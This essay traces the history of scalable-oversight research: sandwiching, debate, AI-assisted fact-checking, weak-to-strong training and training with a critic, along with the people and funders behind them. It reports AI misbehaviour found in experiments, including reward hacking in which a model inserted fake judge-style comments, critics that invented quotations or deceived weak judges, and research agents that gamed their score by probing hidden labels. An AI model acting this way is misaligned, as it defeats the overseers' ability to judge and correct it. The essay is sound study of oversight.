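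Evans and colleagues gave another reason to prefer truthfulness. If developers reward a system for false statements and punish it only for dishonesty, it may come to believe them. It would then pass every test of honesty while still misleading people.

No system can avoid every error, so Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems be held to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that contemporary AI systems should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard could rise as systems improved. One kind of institution would certify systems before release, and another would rule on disputed statements afterwards. Whoever controls these institutions could decide what counts as true, and Evans and colleagues themselves worried about censorship and propaganda.

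*Truthful AI*, published in October 2021, is mostly about governance, but it was developed in close contact with Cotra's proposal. Owen Cotton-Barratt had commented on her draft, and in a footnote she credited him, Hubinger and Owain Evans with suggesting that getting models to answer questions honestly might be a better slogan than hers. Evans co-wrote both *Truthful AI* and TruthfulQA, which had come out a month earlier. Two weeks after *Truthful AI*, Open Philanthropy's request for proposals listed him as a co-author of its truthfulness direction. Within eight months of Cotra's proposal, the people who preferred honesty as a target had a benchmark, a long policy paper and a funding stream, while no one had yet run a sandwiching experiment.

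### A group at New York University

Universities took up sandwiching more slowly. Few academics could both fine-tune large models and run careful experiments with human judges, though Bowman's group had experience with both. Two of Bowman's forum posts from 2022 link to Cotra's post, *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (12 April) and *Artificial Sandwiching* (13 July). In artificial sandwiching, a weaker or deliberately handicapped language model stands in for the non-expert, so researchers can test a supervision method without recruiting and training people.

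In late 2022, a reader reviewing Cotra's post for LessWrong regretted that researchers had done little sandwiching work in the 20 months since it appeared. The only big follow-up the reviewer knew of came from Bowman's group. Meanwhile, "a small cottage industry" of people was using RLHF to make language models do various things. The reviewer thought sandwiching spread less easily because it requires researchers to handicap their own projects for the sake of understanding.

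I find this the most informative evidence on uptake because it separates two things Cotra had proposed together. Human feedback improved products and spread quickly, while hardly anyone tried doing without expert help, which did nothing for a product. Cotra had predicted roughly this, arguing that companies would neglect the step beyond ordinary human feedback. She had also mentioned another possible reason for the delay, which is that the models of 2021 may have been too weak to help non-experts much.

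### From Barnes's call to METR

Barnes's *Call for research on evaluating alignment* drew an offer of help almost at once. A commenter from EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, wrote that many people there would be interested. The group already had software for running the same test on GPT-2, GPT-3 and its own models, and had saved copies of one of those models from different points in its training.

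Another commenter suggested that before measuring whether a model is misaligned, researchers could measure how well it can deceive when it has a reason to, for instance by giving it a secret and interrogating it. Barnes thought this would be useful and had already tried a crude version. The suggestion now looks like an early sign of where her work was heading, since it was to measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

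*More detailed proposal for measuring alignment* turned the original idea into a plan. Contractors would follow detailed instructions and count how often a model was obviously doing worse at a task than it could. It argued that the resulting number might persuade organisations to adopt alignment techniques, and that getting many contractors to follow subtle instructions would be good practice for future alignment work. Cotra had made much the same argument about practical know-how.

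In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's non-profit, hired Barnes and set up a team called ARC Evals to explore independent testing of the newest models, according to an announcement quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. METR dates the plan to become a separate organisation to 19 September 2023 and its new name to 4 December 2023. The progression from a forum post offering advice to a standalone non-profit therefore took a little over two years.

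In Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes said that METR by then mostly measured capabilities rather than alignment. It wanted to test whatever people relied on when they called a system safe, and people thought the models of the time were safe because they couldn't do serious harm, whether or not they were aligned. Barnes expected this to change as models improved, and thought METR might then test whether models were aligned, or whether people could keep control of one that wasn't.

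METR also faces the old problem of latent capability. To conclude that a model can't do something dangerous, it has to rule out that a better prompt or some fine-tuning would bring the ability out. Gwern set out the same rule in 2020, when the stakes were much lower. Barnes told Filan that there was still no systematic way to be confident about this. She would be reassured if researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of a decision that a dangerous task clearly requires, such as recognising when to abandon a failing plan, and the model still could not learn to make it. But in most cases, models did learn when given enough examples.

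Experience with GPT-4 was somewhat more reassuring. Before its release, Barnes's team forecast how quickly the public would find abilities that the testers had missed, and the public found fewer than the team expected. The model improved mostly because OpenAI trained it further, and no single prompting trick suddenly made it much more capable.

Barnes also described a problem with human comparisons. An Anthropic engineer scored zero on one of METR's test tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. Nobody would conclude from this that the engineer lacked the skill, and a single failure by a model is weak evidence for the same reason. METR therefore needs many tasks and has to check each one for hidden faults.

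The 2021 call is connected to METR through Barnes, who wrote the call and founded METR, but the measurements she called for were not METR's main work in 2024. Open Philanthropy's request took up the content of the call more directly than METR did.

### Would it have happened anyway?

There is a strong case that the posts had little influence on work with human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues published the summarising experiment in September 2020, six months before Cotra's post, and she built her proposal on it. By the time of her post, OpenAI had already released its first instruction-following models to customers. Ought, a non-profit that was using GPT-3 to build a research assistant called Elicit, told Cotra that her proposal was "exactly what Ought is doing". Cotra also wrote that the idea was not original.

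Barnes's call has the same weakness, because it asked other people to repeat and extend an experiment that OpenAI had already published. A better candidate for informal influence is a comment from a year earlier, in July 2020. It proposed comparing GPT-3's answers when it played a clever character and a stupid one, in a discussion that Barnes also joined. In 2021, the Codex team, including Barnes, compared the code a model wrote after good and bad examples. The two comparisons are very similar, but Barnes had already written in that discussion that GPT-3 would produce something dumb after a dumb prompt, so she hardly needed to learn this from the commenter.

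The evidence that the posts had an influence is stronger for sandwiching and for the funding. Bowman's paper took the name and design from Cotra and cited her. After Cotra's post, Open Philanthropy went from not seeking applications to offering up to $1 million per project. She had written the post partly to find out whether Open Philanthropy should seek applications, and had said that the discussion would inform that decision. Other things may have affected the decision too, and two of the four research directions in the offer, interpretability and measuring risks, did not come from her proposal.

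Cotra guessed that without Christiano, a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality would have taken another year or so, which raises the related question of whether the work depended on a particular person. The qualification about scale is important because *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) had already trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings. It used ratings of only 2,500 summaries, while Stiennon and colleagues collected more than 64,000 comparisons.

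One test of the guess is when someone unconnected with Christiano first did something comparable. InstructGPT doesn't count, because he and several others from the summarising team co-wrote it. Nor does Anthropic's work, because its founders came from OpenAI and one of them had co-written the summarising paper. In March 2022, 18 months after that paper, DeepMind published a large project that used people's preferences to train a model to support its answers with quotations. But even this team included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback with Christiano at OpenAI.

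The record is consistent with a delay of a year or a longer one, but it can't confirm either. Later groups could read the OpenAI papers, which would have made their work faster, but they also had less reason to hurry because someone had already shown that the method worked. The record does show that few people were involved. Nearly every large early project on human feedback for language models included someone from one team at OpenAI, and I would guess that conversations within that group mattered more than anything its members posted.

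### Who pays for it now

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, remained a major funder of technical safety research. Its later *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety had five main headings: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, transparency, trust from first principles, and alternative approaches. Human feedback, one of four main directions in the 2021 request, no longer had its own heading. Deception, which the 2021 request had discussed mostly as a future danger, now had one because researchers could study it in existing models.

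The largest new source of money for the older questions is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that opened a fund called the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The fund offers up to £1 million per project, and sometimes more, according to the government's grant page, *The Alignment Project*. It started with over £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had raised the total to £27 million by the first awards in 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this.

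UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the fund's two aims, which are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. Many of the questions under the second aim concern scalable oversight and debate, the family of methods that sandwiching was meant to test. UK AISI cautions that this emphasis reflects what its own teams and collaborators have worked on and is not a ranking of importance. Irving proposed debate as a safety method while at OpenAI and later became UK AISI's chief scientist.

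UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. In 2021, Cotra had worried that only a few organisations offered jobs in this kind of work. The number of applicants suggests that lack of interest is no longer the main constraint, although the fund covers far more than her proposal did, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

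One of the 60 projects, run by LawZero, is close to the older idea of using models to help people judge other models. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with the two communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Another project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, uses the theory of incentives to study how AI systems adapt to their users and what those systems should remember or forget.

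Companies that build the most capable models now help pay for outside research on aligning them. Such support would have greatly helped the people who spent the summer of 2020 testing GPT-3 through a text adventure, but it also means that some of the money for independent work comes from firms with a commercial interest in the results. UK AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals, which should limit any one funder's influence over the choice of projects. UK AISI expected to open a second funding round in the summer of 2026.

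## What happened when sandwiching was tried?

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment to be called sandwiching. It simplified Cotra's design to a conversation in which people were given hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that often answered them incorrectly. Later experiments added critiques, debates and trained judges, and many replaced the people with small models.

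### People with an unreliable assistant

Half of the experiment used MMLU, which draws on exams from high-school to professional level. The other half used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Anyone who reads the story carefully can usually answer, so the team allowed only five minutes per question, too little time to read it. The time limit in effect made the participants non-experts, an approach a commenter on Cotra's post had suggested.

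The team hired ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had fine-tuned with RLHF, then another 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
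| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The chatbot closed 55% of the gap between one person working alone and the expert estimate on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. These shares are rough, because the expert estimate of 90% for MMLU was only a guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the experts on QuALITY were ordinary readers with enough time.

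Participants developed some sensible tactics, such as asking for facts and definitions before asking the question itself. They also turned each answer option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat between questions, so that an earlier mistake couldn't influence later answers. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and searched the story to check them.

Bowman and colleagues departed from Cotra's rules in several ways:

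- Nobody trained the model. Participants could only talk to it.
- No experts took part. Their knowledge entered through the answer keys and the published estimates, so there was no expert-trained copy of the model for comparison.
- Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which non-experts supervising a more capable model could not. This probably made little difference, because their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.
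- The team dropped the best participant from each group. These two scored 84% and 89% without help and beat the model, so they weren't really non-experts. But dropping them also made it harder to notice when the model was no help.

The team claimed only that sandwiching experiments were practical with existing models. They did not think chatting would be good enough to supervise more capable systems, partly because people sometimes accepted confident falsehoods. Even when the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

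### Was it oversight or just pooling knowledge?

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts and found a less impressive explanation for part of the result. On MMLU, people may often have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they asked the model nothing.

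An invented example shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%. A model gets 60% right, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the person knows. If the person defers to the model on everything they don't know, the two together score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. That is close to the real results on MMLU, even though the person in the example never catches an error by questioning the model. The person would add nothing if the model knew everything they knew.

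The transcripts don't prove that this happened, because people also talk longer about questions they find hard. On QuALITY, conversation length had no link to success, and the strategy would have been little use because people hadn't read the stories. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people had learned to check the model's work.

Recchia's team then tried to make the shortcut useless by choosing subjects that hardly anyone knows: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The extended version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports a trial in which 192 people answered four two-option questions each. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, while the model alone scored 75%. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half. They were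 also better at rejecting the model's wrong answers, but they still scored lower than the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look into when checking its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer, since 75% of those were right.

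In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The suggestions were also fairly poor, as subject experts judged that only 39% of them would lead a non-expert towards the truth. The experiment is therefore better evidence about this kind of help than about help in general. It does show that people can work hard and end up with a slightly worse answer than the one they were given.

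### Why did the debate studies disagree?

In June 2022, a few months before Bowman's paper, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted. But the models seemed able to detect flaws that they left out of their critiques. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's later CriticGPT found more problems than individual people did, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

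A critique can also mislead, and the reader may not notice. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an opponent who has a reason to point out misleading claims. Two equally capable debaters argue for different answers, and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

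The early results seemed to contradict one another:

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish et al., 2022 (two papers) | People, one or two turns | People | No significant benefit |
| Michael et al., 2023 | People, longer debates | People | 84% correct, against 74% with a single adviser |
| Khan et al., 2024 | Language models | People | 88%, against 60% without a debate |
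| Khan et al., 2024 | Language models | Weaker models | 76%, against 48% without a debate |
| Kenton et al., 2024 | Language models | Weaker models | Beat an assigned adviser, but gave mixed results against no help |

The three New York University studies (two by Parrish, one by Michael) and Khan's all used stories from QuALITY. The studies disagree partly because they differed in how much the judge could check. In Michael's and Khan's, the debaters had the story and could quote from it, but the judge had not read it. Such a judge needs the debaters for information, and a verified quotation is hard to dispute. Kenton's team also tried subjects with no hidden text, where a judge may do just as well thinking about the question without debaters.

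The debaters also differed in skill. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that debate worked for Michael's team with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. Earlier experiments did not always meet this condition.

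The standard of comparison probably matters most. Many studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes this adviser scores 50%. If the adviser is instead a model that chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%. A debate that gets judges to 70% therefore looks like a clear success compared with the first adviser, but a failure compared with the second.

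The easier standard has some merit, since an adviser who argues for false answers imitates a model that is trying to mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that Michael's judges often went wrong because the adviser hid relevant evidence that an opponent would have brought up. But a company deciding whether to use debate also needs to know whether debate works better than accepting the model's own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had worked better than that with human judges and a leading model.

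### Debate with 507 people

The largest question these studies left open was whether debate helps people when there is no hidden story to quote from. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false.

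Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements. Each wrote three short arguments, and neither had special access to the answer. The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions and balanced each group so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single adviser, who defended an assigned answer.

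| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant. It also seemed to carry over when the second question was about a different statement on the same topic, though accuracy there was not clearly better than guessing. Discussing a debate in small groups after reading it brought people no further improvement, and counting their votes worked better than discussion.

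This is the best evidence so far that debate can correct people's mistakes without a hidden text, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its rise may be regression to the mean. Confidence gave some indication of who was right. People who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made little more than a quarter of the judgments.

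Five commercial models that also served as judges, all weaker than the debaters, chose the right statement between 85% and 93% of the time before seeing any debate. Someone who only wanted the truth about mirror life would have done much better to ask one of them than to rely on the human judges. Debate might still be useful if no model can be trusted, but a company that trained a model on verdicts like the human judges' would reward a false answer about 40% of the time.

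Debate did not reliably help the weaker models. Its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 was negative, though not quite statistically significant, and only GPT-5.2 clearly improved when judging without assigned beliefs. Carro and colleagues also told some model judges in advance to hold a false belief about the topic. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. The model may have been playing its assigned part, much as GPT-3 did with the pupil called John, rather than being stubborn.

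### Helping people check facts

Debate did poorly in a large experiment on a more practical task. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers were accurate. More careful human raters, who served as the experts, had labeled each of the 1,918 sentences. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out evidence and gave a verdict.

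The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and a vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers also ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

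The team then tested nine ways of showing the fact-checker's work to people, including a short debate. Only one, showing search results and quoted evidence without a verdict, clearly improved people's judgments of the difficult sentences.

- **Evidence without a verdict.** When the fact-checker had reached the right verdict, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help.
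- **Evidence, reasoning and a verdict.** People did best when the verdict was right, reaching about 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.
- **Debate.** Two write-ups argued for opposite verdicts. People did no better whether the fact-checker was right or wrong, so they may just have ignored the arguments.

With evidence and voting, the combined system was 91.3% accurate. It made about 30% fewer errors than the fact-checker alone, with an error rate of 8.7% compared with 12.3%. This is one of the few cases in which people improved on a model that was better than they were.

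Some of the gain in the last step may have come from practice, though, because the raters who saw the evidence included people from earlier rounds. In a later round, more experienced raters got the combined system to 90.3% without any help. Showing these raters evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the verdict with its reasoning and confidence made them worse. The researchers had also chosen the confidence cut-off by looking at accuracy on the same sentences, so the careful labels had a small influence on the method.

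*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out a bigger problem with sending people only the cases where a model is unsure: they would never see its confidently wrong answers. A model trying to deceive its supervisors would presumably sound confident. The paper suggests testing assistance on confidently wrong answers, and asking people for their own judgment before they see any advice.

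### When a model plays the non-expert

Experiments with people are slow, which is probably why many researchers use a weak model in place of the non-expert. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

In the best-known early example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. The fine-tuned GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model. When training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The gains were much smaller for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to the fuzzy ones that interested Cotra.

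A weak model is an imperfect substitute for a person. It has usually learned from much the same text as the strong model, so the two may share blind spots that a person wouldn't have, or the weak model's mistakes may be unusually easy for the strong one to correct. It also doesn't grow more confident after 20 minutes of fruitless searching, or get better with practice as the fact-checkers did. In the debate study with 507 people, debate helped people but usually failed to help models on the same questions. A method's success or failure with a model as judge therefore may not predict how well it works with people.

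Model judges are more obviously relevant to how companies now train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's judgments replace human ratings as the reward. Companies could use each generation of models to judge the next, so that weaker models would judge stronger ones in practice.

### Training with a critic

In most debate experiments, models that have already been trained debate each other, and a judge then gives a verdict. Kenton and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used debate to train a model. The team included Rohin Shah, who had discussed GPT-3's sandbagging and the business owner's contract on the forums. They chose competition mathematics because a program can check the final answers, and they did not use those answers in training.

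1. The model being trained, of about the level of Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same model, with different instructions, writes a short critique of that solution.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

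For comparison, they trained another copy without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, a failure known as reward hacking. The model had learned to insert comments into its solutions that were made to look like the judge's. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

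With a critic, the judge maintained roughly its earlier accuracy for much longer, and the model's ability did not collapse. The best accuracy was also slightly higher.

| How the model was trained | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge. Burns's team would have calculated a different share, because they would have started from the weak model's own accuracy. Flash Lite solved 66.7% of the problems by itself. Measured from there, training without a critic already closed 56% of the gap, and the critic raised this to 76%. Both calculations are legitimate, so a share means little without its starting point.

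The model with a critic stayed accurate, which is the more useful result because on a fuzzy task nobody could see accuracy peak and stop the training in time. But the game needed careful balancing. In early trials the critic won nearly every time by writing at great length, which impressed the judge, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think a critic would normally learn to fool the judge without such limits. When they weakened the judge further, the critic began inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

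A separate experiment by Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, was less encouraging. Debate made their solver more accurate, but their critic increasingly deceived the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells's team used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve, and think this led the team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning time. These differences make the two results hard to compare. Kenton's team has not yet tried its method on tasks without a checkable answer, and warns that persuasive nonsense may be much harder to spot there.

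Debate may not be the best use of two strong models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in 2026, tested a method in which two different models try to resolve their disagreement for the judge. With weak models as judges, this beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Nobody seems to have tried it with human judges yet, and cooperation could be a weakness if both models tended to mislead in the same direction.

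### What happens as the gap grows?

Cotra wanted evidence that a method would keep working on much larger models. Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure this in 2025 by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. They gave each side a chess-style rating and used four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They also considered chains of oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one.

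At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about 9%, they estimated the chance of success at about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. Elasky and colleagues, summarising this work, note that the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. These numbers depend heavily on the rules of the games, and an overseer in real life may be able to choose better rules. Still, the results are no reason to assume that a method that works across a small gap will keep working across a larger one.

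### Agents that close the gap themselves

In April 2026, Anthropic reported what at first looks like a near-complete solution to the weak-to-strong problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a 4-billion-parameter model to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, using labels from a model one-eighth its size. The agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared their findings.

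Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 0.23 of the gap. After five more days, the agents had closed 0.97 of it. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, this took 800 hours of agent work and cost about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, started from the probe that Collin Burns and colleagues developed in 2022 to find truth inside a network without using any correct answers.

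The 0.97 is less impressive as a result about oversight because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see what share of the gap each attempt had closed. Although they couldn't see the correct labels, this feedback depended on them and influenced the choice of method, which Wentworth's rule against expert involvement was meant to prevent.

The agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On a programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, without needing either model's judgment. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and concluded that such methods need testing on entirely new data.

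The researchers did some of that testing. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems after some adjustment to its settings, while another worked on mathematics but not on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They think they may have drawn out the larger model's knowledge badly. For now, the experiment is evidence that agents can search quickly for methods when they have a score to aim at, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone has found a method that works without one.

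### When the experts fall behind

All these experiments needed somebody who knew the right answers, and tasks that were suitable in 2022 may not be now. GPT-4 scored 75% on questions of law and surgery, which left many errors for experts to catch, but a current model would make far fewer.

In mathematics, leading models can now solve problems that the best mathematicians could not. Researchers can still run experiments because a program can often check an answer or a proof, as in the training experiment with a critic. But such tasks aren't fuzzy, so researchers still have to show that a method that works on them also works when the only check is another person's opinion.

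There are several ways to keep an expert above the model for a while longer:

- **More time.** A person who has spent a day with a long report or a large program can check someone who had five minutes. QuALITY already used this approach, and it doesn't require the expert to be cleverer than the model.
- **Problems already solved.** *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes giving non-experts and AI agents research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. The finished research then serves as the answer key.
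- **Several partial experts.** *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer. A specialist may still be able to say that one particular answer is wrong.

The last idea gives a usable measurement even though nobody knows the right answers. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one wrong option, with each wrong option equally likely to be ruled out. If the model picks the ruled-out option on 5% of questions, it is wrong on about 15%, since there are three wrong options per question, and its accuracy is about 85%. The method fails if specialists tend to rule out only obviously bad answers, since a good model would avoid those anyway.

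Experts can still check many fuzzy tasks. Careful raters can check claims in a chatbot's answers, and an experienced software developer can tell whether a plan for a program is complete. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the second task for a sandwiching experiment. A user who knows little about software guides a model as it writes the requirements for a product. The aim is for these requirements to come close to what the model would write under an expert's supervision.

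This is closer to Cotra's idea than another multiple-choice test would be, and its advantage should last even as models get better at software, because the user remains the authority on what they wanted. Experts are needed only to judge whether the plan would deliver it. Medical and legal advice work the same way, although a patient may be wrong about what they would want if they understood the options better.

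### Was Wentworth right?

Wentworth's 80% prediction was that a solution to sandwiching that worked across subjects would need major conceptual progress. A fair test of such a solution would probably include these requirements:

- Non-experts use the same method in several unrelated subjects, and at least some of the tasks are fuzzy.
- Expert answers play no part in choosing or adjusting the method, and experts mark the results only once it is fixed.
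- The method closes most of the gap between non-expert and expert supervision, and beats simply accepting the model's answer.
- It still works when researchers repeat the experiment with a substantially stronger model.

No published result comes close to meeting all four requirements. Bowman's participants did better than the model in two very different tests, but they saw the answers as they went along, and on one test they may mostly have been pooling knowledge. The fact-checking team beat its model on a realistic task, but only one, and the benefit of showing people evidence disappeared as they gained experience. Training with a critic kept expert answers out of the reward, but it has worked only in mathematics and with a model as the judge. The agents' result of 0.97 doesn't meet the second requirement. Companies also don't seem to be relying on an unpublished solution. *Comprehension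 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading lab using these methods in production.

Wentworth's prediction has therefore held up so far, but this is only modest evidence for it, because hardly anyone has run the full experiment. Suppose Wentworth was right in 2021 to put the chance that existing ideas were enough at 20%. If they were enough, the small amount of work since then might have had a 30% chance of showing it. The lack of a solution should then raise the probability that they were not enough from 80% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 85%. If researchers had done enough work to have an 80% chance of finding a solution with existing ideas, assuming those ideas were enough, then failing to find one would have raised the probability to 95%.
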